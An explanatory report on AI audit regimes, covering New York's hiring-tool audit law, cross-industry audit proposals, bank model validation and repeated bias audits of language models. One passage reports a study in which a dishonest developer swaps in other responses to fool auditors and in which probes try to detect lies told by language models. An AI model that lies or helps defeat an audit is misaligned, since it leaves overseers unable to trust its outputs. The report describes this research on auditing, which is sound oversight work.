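In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and published their data and code. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit. Two of the six authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination in hiring.

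In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. That is compatible with the nine low ratios out of 386 in the earlier study, because a full audit can contain more than 20 ratios and needs only one low ratio to be counted in the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

Some of those low ratios may be due to chance. In one of DCWP's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them an impact ratio of 0.789. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to about 0.90. The 2% rule addresses this problem by letting auditors leave out such small groups, but it repeatedly removes information about the same people. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20% of impact ratios under this rule, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

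Missing information about applicants is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants, and several audits lacked these details for far more people than they had them for. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the lowest and highest rate a group could have if every unidentified applicant belonged to it:

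lowest rate = known successes ÷ (known applicants + unidentified applicants)

highest rate = (known successes + unidentified applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unidentified applicants)

Suppose another 50 people applied to the retail chain without stating their sex. Of the 200 applicants known to be women, 95 scored above the median, and the men's scoring rate is 52%. If all 50 were women who scored below the median, the women's rate would be 95 ÷ 250, or 38%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.91 to 0.73. If all 50 were women who scored above it, the ratio would rise to 1.12. Among audits that stated how many applicants were unidentified, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 in this way. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed that unidentified applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, the share was 28%.

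The source of the data was also often doubtful. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, 16% used test data, and the rest did not make the source clear. One auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results could not show how the tool treats people. Several employers appeared to have posted the same results for the same tools, probably because the auditor had pooled their data. Readers could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the results.

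Some of the faults violated the rules. The audits omitted the date the employer began using the tool in 86% of cases, and 54% reported at least one impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rules require. The rules allowed most of the other faults. Auditors have also complained about the rules. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists data reliability, the choice of metrics and the range of groups covered among the problems encountered in building software for these audits.

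### Enforcement and changes in 2026

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, which works poorly for this law because applicants rejected by a tool may never learn that the employer used one. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enforcement action by the department.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. An instance is not a company, and "potential" leaves room for innocent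 explanations, but the gap is too wide to put down to a difference in strictness. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the review also criticised how the department took in complaints, kept records and reviewed bias audits. (They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

DCWP promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations but has not announced any change to the rules. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which covers July 2026 to June 2027, lists planned rules on hidden fees, self-storage and the dismissal of delivery workers, among other subjects, but none on hiring tools. DCWP could still investigate more employers under the existing rules.

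City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires the city's technology department to study how such tools affect the hiring and work of the city's own employees. The law leaves Local Law 144 unchanged and expires once the department submits its report.

The federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule may soon be withdrawn, which may matter more. Local Law 144 has no pass mark, so it depends on other laws to create consequences for a low ratio. Without the guidelines, employers would have less to fear from publishing a bad audit, but also less reason to fix the tool.

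### Which failures come from the sector-specific design

The narrow definition of a covered tool explains part of the low number of audits. Two employers can use the same model and only one of them need an audit, because the definition depends on how much weight an employer gives the model's output. Gerchick and colleagues cite research by Groves and colleagues that found industry lobbying shaped this definition. The city could widen the definition and still cover only hiring. Wright and colleagues suggest including every system that uses applicants' data to score or rank them, however the employer says it uses the result.

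Employers also decide for themselves whether the definition applies to them, and even a broad definition would fail if they could ignore it without anyone noticing. A general-purpose law that let companies classify their own systems would have the same weakness. City & State (2026) reports that a state audit criticised the city for relying on self-reporting outside hiring too, where agencies declare which AI tools they use. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the regulator before they use a tool, and that the regulator publish all audits in one place.

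Weak enforcement made both problems worse. A single law covering every sector would not fix enforcement, because its regulator would have many more systems to check. It also would not supply the missing data on applicants' sex and race, or make a company publish a result that could be used against it in court.

The sector-specific design is more plausibly to blame for placing the duty on employers. Employment law mainly governs the relationship between an employer and a worker, so a law built on it tends to leave out the company that made the software. But the city also had little power over developers based elsewhere, and a state or national hiring law could impose duties on them directly. This might be easier under a general-purpose law, which would not start from the employment relationship.

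The remaining faults came from using too little knowledge of hiring. Someone who knew how recruiters use scores would have tested the employer's actual cut-off, and someone who knew federal employment law would have included age and disability, which it already covers. A consumer and labour agency that also licenses pedicabs and sightseeing guides enforces the city's audit law, while the city's Commission on Human Rights enforces the ban on discrimination. New York used two of the four ways to make an audit sector-specific, a hiring law and a measure from employment practice, but not specialist auditors or a specialist regulator.

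The law is therefore a weak test of the full case for sector-specific audits, which relies on expert judgement and a regulator able to act. It is a better test of a more limited version, in which a city borrows one formula from a field and leaves the rest to the companies. That version has produced some new information. Because every auditor had to report the same kinds of rates, researchers could combine 116 audits in one dataset. A general-purpose law would have to find a comparable measure for each use, or accept audits that can't be compared with one another.

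## The case for general-purpose audits

Suppose the software company in the hiring example also adapted its ranking model to score applicants for flats and for college places. New York's audit law would cover the version for employers but neither of the others. Supporters of general-purpose audits want one scheme for all three. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some uses of AI fall between regulators, so no sector's audit reaches them.
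2. The same techniques fail in similar ways in different industries.
3. People who can audit AI are too scarce for every agency to build its own team.
4. Common criteria make results comparable and auditors easier to supervise.

Someone could accept all four and still wonder what the audits should have in common. It might be the steps an auditor follows, the pass mark, or the way a company manages its AI.

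### How well the premises hold

Couriers who find work through an app are often self-employed, so an audit duty built on employment law might not cover the software that assigns their deliveries. The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would make large companies assess their automated decisions in areas including self-employment, utilities, housing and legal services. It would also let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) add other areas.

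General laws have gaps too. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on automated decisions, covers seven fields, but in employment it covers only work that may create an "employer-employee relationship", which could leave out the same courier. The federal bill lists financial services but applies only to companies under the FTC's jurisdiction, which excludes banks. Still, a general law has an advantage when a new use appears if it lets a regulator extend the list of covered decisions. The regulator can then close the gap with a new rule, whereas a set of sector laws may need a new statute.

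Training data provides the clearest example of the premise that industries share failures. An employer knows how well the people it hired have performed but not how rejected applicants would have done, and a lender knows which borrowers repaid but not whether the people it turned away would have. A model built from either set of records learns from a sample filtered by earlier decisions, and an auditor needs the same statistical training to notice the problem in both places. Defenders of sector-specific audits can accept this and point to failures specific to one field, such as the trouble DNA software has with mixtures from relatives. Examples can make either case plausible, but they can't establish what share of failures is common to all industries.

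*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock et al., 2022) provides evidence that expertise is scarce. Its search for everyone involved in AI auditing or closely related work found 438 people at 189 organisations. Of the 152 who answered its survey, only 56 had taken part in an audit. The field has grown since, but regulators need many people. The federal bill would require the FTC to appoint at least 50 people to a new technology bureau, and doing the same at a dozen agencies would take at least 600.

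However, a general law concentrates expertise only if legislators pay for it. Colorado's legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 for the first year of the new law, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. The survey also counts against a central auditor. Among all respondents, 73% wanted several agencies to regulate AI, each in its own domain, and a central oversight body was among the group's lowest priorities. Most of these respondents were researchers and advocates who had never conducted an audit, and 90 of the 152 were in the United States, so the figure reflects American opinion in the field more than what working auditors have learned.

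The survey better supports the premise about comparison. Only 7% of auditors said they used a standardised framework and set of tools, and most had built their own, often for one kind of use. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their process, only four supplied any audit results. Readers of such audits cannot tell whether a system passed because it was good or because the test was easy.

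Comparable results matter mainly within a sector, though. An employer choosing between two hiring tools needs ratios that mean the same thing, but nobody needs to know whether a hiring tool is fairer than a program that reads chest scans. A supervisor of auditors, by contrast, can check in much the same way in every sector whether an auditor was independent, kept the evidence and reported the failed tests. A consultancy that audits both a bank and a hospital could answer to one supervisor instead of two. Shared supervision is the strongest part of the general-purpose case, although survey respondents gave low priority to accrediting auditors. Costanza-Chock and colleagues nevertheless recommend a formal system for evaluating auditors.

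### Three versions of the proposal

"General-purpose audit" can mean three different schemes. The table applies each to the invented hiring product and to a program that looks for tumours on scans.

| What is common | Hiring product | Scan-reading program |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure | An independent auditor checks the product against hiring law and publishes the result | An independent auditor checks the program against medical-device law and publishes the result |
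| The threshold | The product fails if any impact ratio is below 0.8 | The program fails if it flags one age group much less often than another |
| The management standard | The auditor checks how the software company identifies and handles risks | The auditor checks how the program's maker identifies and handles risks |

### A common procedure

Lam and colleagues have worked out a common procedure in detail, the criterion audit. They define it as an independent external evaluation of whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a "normative framework", such as a law or a published standard. They model it on the financial audit, in which an outside accountant checks a company's financial statements against published accounting rules. Investors rely on the accountant's opinion because they cannot inspect the books themselves. A criterion audit would let regulators, customers and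 the public rely on an AI auditor in the same way.

The criterion audit has four required features:

- The criteria are standardised and public, so that readers know what the auditor tested.
- The audit has a narrow aim, which is to measure compliance with the chosen framework or give assurance about it.
- The auditor has standardised training and accreditation, and follows a professional code.
- The auditor or the company publishes at least enough of the results for readers to understand whether the system complies.

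The auditor first uses questionnaires or interviews to find out what the system does and which processes around it matter, then checks the company's documents against the criteria.

This procedure works across industries because the auditor can change the framework to suit each one. For the hiring product, the auditor would take the criteria from New York's law, and for a credit model, from fair-lending law. Someone who favours sector-specific criteria could therefore accept a general-purpose procedure. NTIA prefers sector rules with some cross-sector capacity, which is compatible with that combination.

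The comparison with finance has a weakness. A bank and a supermarket both report in money, so many of the same accounting rules suit both, but there is no common unit for a missed tumour and an unfair rejection. A criterion audit is only as good as the framework it uses. Lam and colleagues also cite a worry from research on financial auditing, the "regress of mistrust". The public has to trust the auditor instead of the company, so the auditor needs auditing too.

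Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025), in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*, built a common procedure from existing audits instead. They work at WIK, a German research institute for communications services. They analysed studies of two problems on online platforms. One was the moderation of illegal and harmful content, and the other was self-preferencing, in which a platform recommends its own products over those of rivals. From both, they derived one process:

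1. Describe the risk, and decide which parts of the system to examine.
2. Choose a method that can produce the kind of finding the auditor wants, such as a description or a causal explanation.
3. Choose the indicators to measure.
4. Plan how to collect and label the data.
5. Deal with ethical and technical obstacles.
6. Analyse the data, check that the findings are robust, and report them.

Many audit techniques carry over directly from one sector to another. In a "sock-puppet" audit, for example, the auditor creates accounts that imitate users with chosen characteristics and records what the platform shows them. The auditor could use an account posing as a teenager to count the harmful videos a platform recommends, or one posing as a shopper to record how high a shop ranks its own brand. Harpenau and colleagues found that outsiders can sometimes conduct meaningful audits with little access,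 but that a platform's help can make the findings much more precise and causes easier to establish.

The process requires an auditor to choose an indicator, but the right one depends on the domain. Measuring harmful content takes legal knowledge to decide which posts are illegal. Measuring self-preferencing takes economic expertise to estimate where a product would have ranked if the platform had no stake in it. The labels, the baseline and the threshold for an unacceptable result all depend on the problem.

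The two problems are also similar, since both concern large online platforms that an auditor can visit as a user. The working paper is good evidence that one procedure can address two different legal concerns within an industry, but weaker evidence that one procedure could work for both a platform and a hospital, where an auditor can't pose as a large number of patients.

### A common threshold

Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 older patients have a tumour, but only 5 in every 1,000 younger ones. A perfect scan-reading program would flag exactly those patients, so its flagging rates would be 2% and 0.5%, a ratio of 0.25. It would fail an audit that borrowed the minimum ratio of 0.8 from hiring. To pass, the program would have to miss 14 of the 20 tumours in older patients or raise 11 false alarms among younger ones.

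A different measure, such as the share of tumours missed in each group, would suit the scans better, but then there would no longer be a common threshold. Reid Blackman, who runs the AI ethics consultancy Virtue, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that a system cannot satisfy every statistical definition of fairness at once. An auditor therefore has to make an ethical judgement about which definition fits the use.

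Legislators can avoid this problem by writing a general standard without a number. The *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025*, a U.S. House bill covering decisions from hiring to bail, would prohibit "unjustified" differences in how an algorithm affects protected groups. A developer could justify a difference by showing that it is necessary for a substantial and legitimate purpose, unless an alternative would serve that purpose with a smaller difference. The scan-reading program should pass, because finding tumours is such a purpose. But to reach that verdict, the auditor has to know how common the disease is in each group and whether a better test exists. Applying the same standard in another sector would require different knowledge.

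### A common management standard

The third version examines how a company manages AI and lets the company choose its own thresholds. The main example is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control the AI it builds or uses. The organisation must assess its risks and how its AI systems could affect people and society, monitor the results, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists controls, and the organisation explains in a "statement of applicability" which ones it uses and why it leaves out the others.

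ISO writes standards but does not certify organisations against them. A certification body, usually a private company paid by the applicant, first checks whether the organisation is ready and then whether it follows its management system in practice. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific rules, including on auditors' competence, to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. National accreditation bodies, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, can assess certifiers against it.

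A certificate thus records an independent auditor's conclusion about an organisation's management system, within a stated scope. It does not show that any particular model is accurate or fair. The company in the hiring example could hold a certificate even if its product had an impact ratio of 0.75 for women, provided it had followed its own process for assessing that risk and deciding how to respond. The certificate would also not cover the cut-off that the retail chain chose, because the chain is a separate organisation. Anyone relying on a certificate should at least check that its scope includes the relevant team and product.

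Of the three versions, this one relies most on the premises about scarce expertise and easier supervision. The same certifier can work in many industries, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets specific requirements that accreditation bodies can check. For the same reason, the certificate is the least informative about what happens to an applicant or a patient.

### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

The Algorithmic Accountability Act would apply to companies that use automated systems in critical decisions and have more than $50 million in average annual receipts, more than $250 million in equity value, or data on more than a million people, households or devices. It would also apply to smaller companies that supply them with such systems, if the suppliers have more than $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity value. The act would therefore impose duties on developers as well as deployers, unlike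 New York's hiring law.

Each company would have to conduct an impact assessment before and after deployment. Much of the assessment would cover what New York's audits leave out. The company would compare a new process with the one it replaced, test performance under real conditions as well as in trials, and look for differences by age and disability as well as race and sex. It would also document the training data and give reasons for any serious harm it left uncorrected. Many of these duties would apply only "to the extent possible", and a company that could not fulfil one would have to record why.

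The company would assess itself, and independent auditing is only one of several ways it could consult outsiders. The FTC would receive a yearly summary, while the full assessment could stay private. The public would see a smaller set of facts in a searchable repository, such as what each system decides and which metrics the company uses to assess it, but the repository would not have to include the results of bias tests.

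The bill also shows how hard it is to keep one scheme for every use. It would let the FTC set specific requirements for each category of decision, and would require the FTC to share the summaries with agencies that already regulate the relevant field. The common part is a list of questions, to which the FTC could add as many sector-specific requirements as it wanted.

The bill has made little progress. As of early September 2026, the bill-tracking site LegiScan's page *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) showed no Senate action since the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee in June 2025, and listed the House version as in committee since September 2025. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027. Even if the bill were enacted, the FTC would have two years to write the rules, and companies would have another two before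 the rules took effect.

The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act shows that a cross-industry bill can require a real audit. A developer would first judge for itself whether its algorithm could plausibly cause harm. If so, it would have to hire an independent auditor that had not helped build the system and had no financial interest in the company beyond the fee. A developer could avoid the audit by finding no plausible harm, much as New York's employers avoid theirs by deciding that the law does not apply to them. But the developer would have to send that finding to the FTC with an explanation, so a regulator could at least challenge it.

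### Colorado's law

Colorado went further than Congress by enacting a cross-industry law, but later removed the requirement closest to an audit, which was for impact assessments. The original AI Act of 2024 required deployers of high-risk systems to complete these assessments every year and within 90 days of a modification, according to HR Dive. That act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), let the deployer or a contractor complete the assessment, so it did not require an independent audit.

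Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. The replacement followed on 14 May, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

The Colorado General Assembly dropped the impact assessment from the new law and did not replace it with an audit. Developers must give deployers instructions, known limitations and a description of the kinds of training data. Deployers must tell people that they use an automated system. If the retail chain rejected an applicant in Colorado, it would have 30 days to explain in plain language what part the hiring product played. The applicant could ask to correct wrong facts, though not the score itself, and could request a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". But the law would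 not require anyone to calculate the impact ratio for women, so the pattern across applicants could stay hidden.

The law applies to organisations of any size, including non-profits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), but four of the seven fields have special arrangements. Insurers subject to the state's separate rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. The law exempts medical devices that the FDA oversees, and most of its duties do not apply to health-care organisations covered by federal privacy law, except when they act as employers. Lenders and schools can rely on notices they already send under federal law. The legislature also told the attorney general to take "sector-specific practices" into account in the rules on explanations.

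These exceptions avoid duplication, and some of the existing rules are stricter than Colorado's. But the exceptions also suggest that a general law tends to give way to sector-specific rules where an industry already has a regulator, and so applies mainly to industries without one. That fits the premise about gaps better than the hope that one scheme could cover every use.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state was still consulting on draft rules in late October 2026. According to Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the attorney general had said that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw wanted the duties to start at least twelve months after the final rules.

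### Audit-washing

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu object to any audit that lacks clear standards, whether general or sector-specific. In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, they argue that a poor audit can be worse than none, because it lets a company claim credit for meeting norms it has not met. They call this "audit-washing", by analogy with greenwashing.

One of their examples resembles a management certificate. When the FTC settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme, which judges the company largely against its own goals. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance during a period when several courts had ruled against it, including in cases that suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit is stricter in one respect, because outsiders wrote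 the requirements, but the company still decides how much risk to accept.

Their longer example is the civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018. The auditors were independent enough to write a scathing 89-page report, published in July 2020. But they had no predetermined standard to apply, so it was unclear what passing or failing would mean, and nobody could compel the company to act. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said that Facebook would not make every change the auditors wanted. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 80% of auditors had likewise recommended changes that the audited organisation did not make.

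The objection is serious for general-purpose audits. Legislators who want one requirement to suit lending, medicine and hiring will be tempted to write "appropriate" or "reasonable", and a company can satisfy those words by doing very little. But sector-specific audits can have the same problem. The forensic scientists who wrote the DNA standard asked only for "sufficient" studies. Goodman and Trehu want every scheme to specify who conducts the audit, what it examines, why and by what method, though they do not expect audits to look the same in every sector. A general law can be precise about much of this without relying on sector-specific knowledge. For example, it can prohibit auditors from selling other services to their clients, or require that a pass mark be set before testing begins.

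Defining audits precisely also has risks. In a 2022 survey, 47% of respondents wanted the law to define what an audit involves, and 53% wanted it to provide only standards and guidelines. Liz O'Sullivan, then head of the audit company Parity, feared that without a definition, disingenuous firms would rush to sell audits. Cathy O'Neil, who runs ORCAA, feared that legislators would define audits too narrowly. New York's law has since provided an example of the narrowness O'Neil feared, because its exact formula for scoring tools leaves out the employer's own cut-off.

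## Auditing the trained model

An auditor who examines only the trained model ignores everything built around it. In the hiring product, the auditor might examine the ranking model but not the CV parser, the interview score or the cut-off.

The boundary is less clear for a language model, which produces nothing until someone writes a prompt. Its answers also depend on settings such as the "temperature", which controls how random they are. An auditor is therefore assessing the model together with particular prompts and settings, and has to record both.

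### How the audit works

The audit has five steps:

1. **Fix the version.** An auditor who holds the model file can identify it by a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the auditor records the name requested, the version that answered, the settings and the date.
2. **Choose the inputs.** These may be real cases, or invented ones that differ in a single detail.
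3. **Record the outputs.**
4. **Compare them with a criterion** set before the test.
5. **State the uncertainty** in the result.

Suppose the ranking model passes only if a degree from a women's college lowers an applicant's score by less than 3 points on average. The auditor writes 400 pairs of applicant records. The records in each pair are identical except that one applicant attended a women's college and the other a mixed college of the same standing. The women's-college applicants score 2.1 points lower on average, and the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 12 points.

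standard error = 12 ÷ √400 = 0.6

95% interval = 2.1 ± (1.96 × 0.6), or 0.9 to 3.3 points

The estimate of 2.1 is below the limit, but the interval extends past it, so the auditor cannot yet conclude that the model passes. If the auditor tested 1,600 pairs and found the same average and spread, the interval would narrow to between 1.5 and 2.7 points, and the model would pass.

For some criteria, a single counterexample is enough to prove a violation. Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022), in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, give the example of a flight-search site that claims to list the cheapest flights first. The auditor runs searches and checks whether any flight is listed above a cheaper one. Finding no violation doesn't prove compliance, because an auditor can rarely try every possible input. If 300 randomly chosen searches reveal no violation, the auditor can be 95% confident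 that the violation rate is below about 1% (roughly 3 divided by the number of searches). On a site with a million searches a day, that could still mean close to 10,000 wrong lists a day.

Other requirements are hard to turn into a test. Le Merrer and colleagues point out that an auditor can easily check compliance with a rule against showing advertisements to children under nine, but a rule against showing them shocking videos requires someone to decide what is shocking.

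### Reasons to examine the model alone

An auditor can specify a model more exactly than they can specify a product or an organisation. Two auditors with the same file, inputs and settings should get the same scores, or the same spread of scores if the model's answers involve chance. The company then can't easily argue that the auditor tested the wrong thing.

The auditor can also repeat the test whenever the developer retrains the model, without waiting for new applicants. Because the auditor invented the records, they know exactly what the records contain, whereas the data used in New York's hiring audits often lacked applicants' sex or race.

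The third advantage is that auditing a shared model avoids duplicate audits. If 200 employers buy the same ranking model, they could all learn about the women's-college penalty from a single audit. Auditing a foundation model could avoid even more duplication, because many developers adapt the same model for their own products.

Developers often resist giving auditors access to a model's internal workings, citing trade secrets and privacy. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much that access helps auditors. The researchers simulated auditors by training small neural networks, called probes, on three audit tasks. They varied each probe's level of access to the audited model, its number of queries, and its size, which represented computing power.

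One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Seeing the model's internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, and an auditor mainly needs enough of them to estimate two averages.

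Access mattered much more when the developer might cheat. In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. Access to the raw score behind each prediction raised the probes' score by 0.08 on average, and access to the model's internal layers raised it by about another 0.11.

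The third task was to detect lies told by four language models. With access to one internal layer and 100 transcripts, the probes scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 they reached with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers. But even with the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on other kinds.

An auditor could therefore measure the ranking model's bias through queries alone, as long as the answers are genuine. An auditor who does not trust the developer needs either internal access or a copy of the model to run. The exact figures for the first two tasks probably won't carry over to commercial products, because the models were tiny, with five inputs each, and trained on artificial data.

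### How US banks validate models

Banks have a longer record of examining models. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017.

The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) defines a model as a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A model has three components, which deliver data and assumptions, process them, and turn the estimates into useful business information. A bank's model therefore need not involve machine learning, and it includes the data feed and the report a manager reads as well as any trained model.

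Under SR 11-7, a model could cause harm because it contained errors or because someone misused it, for example by applying it to a product it wasn't designed for. Banks were supposed to test a model's accuracy and stability, how it handled extreme inputs, and its effect on any other model that used its results.

The guidance's central requirement was "effective challenge", which meant that reviewers needed the incentive to find faults, the competence to recognise them and the influence to get them fixed. These reviewers could be the bank's own staff, in which case the validation was a first-party audit.

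On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the three parts of validation. Take an invented bank whose model predicts that 300 of 10,000 borrowers will default:

- **Conceptual soundness:** reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. They might ask whether the data include a recession.
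- **Outcomes analysis:** they compare predictions with events. If 450 borrowers default, the model may need adjusting or rebuilding.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** they check whether changes in the bank's customers or in the market have made the model less reliable.

Under the new guidance, a bank should generally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent business need makes that impossible, the bank should consider extra controls, such as limits on how it uses the model. A bank that buys a model may never see the code or the development data, but the Federal Reserve still advises it to validate the model and monitor its results.

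The agencies have narrowed the guidance in other ways. A "model" must now be complex. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

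The most important exclusion is generative AI, along with AI agents that act on a bank's behalf. On 4 November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a separate framework for bank examiners to use for these systems. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) The framework suggests that examiners may classify risk by the consequences of a failure, the authority the bank has given the system and the degree of human oversight, instead of by technical sophistication. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate payments may pose a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts (OCC, 2026). The framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

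The banking guidance shows that supervisors can describe model validation in terms that suit many kinds of model, but not how many faulty models validation has caught. For the newest systems, the OCC has focused more on what a bank lets the system do than on the model itself.

### What happened to four audited models in a year

A bank that builds its own credit model decides when to change it, but a company that rents a language model over the internet leaves that decision to the provider. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated the same audit three times over 13 months to study how this affects the result.

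Each language model acted as a venture investor. It read a startup pitch and a short founder profile, then decided whether to invest and how much to invest in euros. The profiles differed only in the founder's university, name and matching pronouns. The names signalled gender and one of six origins, such as French or Han Chinese. The elite universities were Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, and the comparison universities were Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology.

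These details made 216 profiles, and each model judged every profile 25 times, so a single pitch took 5,400 calls per model. Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026. In October 2026, six models judged six pitches each. In total, Facchini made 248,400 calls to models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic.

The main result was a premium for founders from elite universities. Facchini measured it as Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference relative to the spread of the data:

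*d* = (average for elite founders − average for other founders) ÷ standard deviation of the amounts

A founder who received no investment counted as zero. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is a small effect. The table follows the four original models.

| Model audited in September 2025 | Premium (*d*) | What happened to it | Successor's premium in September 2026 (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | Still available under the same name, with a premium of 0.37 in September 2026 | 0.34 |
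| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.42 | Google shut it down | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.24 | The hosting company withdrew it from the access route used for the audit | 0.77 |
| Mistral Large 2411 | 0.23 | Mistral retired it | 0.51 |

Only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name for a second audit. Its elite premium had fallen from €16,950 to €12,966, and its premium for French names from a *d* of 0.30 to zero. Facchini tested nine such effects together and found that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005). But none of the nine changes was statistically significant on its own after accounting for the small number of founder names and for multiple tests. The study is therefore better evidence that GPT-4.1's behaviour changed than that its elite premium shrank.

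The cause is also unknown. The prompts were identical on both dates. OpenAI might have changed the way it ran GPT-4.1, which Facchini calls "version drift", or put a different model behind the name, which would be "product drift". The 2025 responses do not identify the version that produced them, so the only evidence that they came from GPT-4.1 is the code that requested it.

Each successor had a different overall pattern of effects from the model it replaced. But Facchini measured the old and new models a year apart in every pair except OpenAI's, so the passage of time could explain some of the differences.

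DeepSeek's pair shows how a narrow criterion can mislead. The gap between elite and other founders in how often they received any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An audit limited to founders who received money would show an apparent improvement, because the gap in amounts fell from €30,435 to €9,403. The choice of measure matters too. For Mistral's pair, *d* more than doubled although the gap in euros shrank from €24,084 to €19,691, because the newer model's amounts varied much less.

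### When an audit result expires

A hiring audit in New York stays valid for a year, which is longer than any notice period Facchini found in providers' documents. Those periods ranged from none to six months for generally available models, and no contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. In the two cases where Facchini could compare promised and actual notice, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months instead of six.

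A provider may also serve a different model under the same name. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It disclosed this in a changelog, but a company that didn't read it could have kept relying on an audit of the older model.

A provider can change a model the day after an audit, so an expiry date would not solve the problem. Facchini recommends repeating the audit when the model changes and labelling every response with the model version that produced it. Both are sensible, but version labels would not reveal every change. The elite premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks while the recorded version stayed the same. Facchini repeated each model's test only once, so the rise might be ordinary variation between runs. To tell whether a model had changed, auditors would first need to run the test several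 times close together and measure how much the results vary.

A company can avoid most of this by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. It then controls when the model changes, and an audit of one version stays relevant for as long as the company uses that version.

### Auditing a class of models

Facchini also proposes auditing a whole class of models, such as a provider's successive models. Facchini argues that some biases are common to the whole class, perhaps because developers train their models on similar data. If so, a regulator could still rely on a finding about the class after the individual models are no longer in use.

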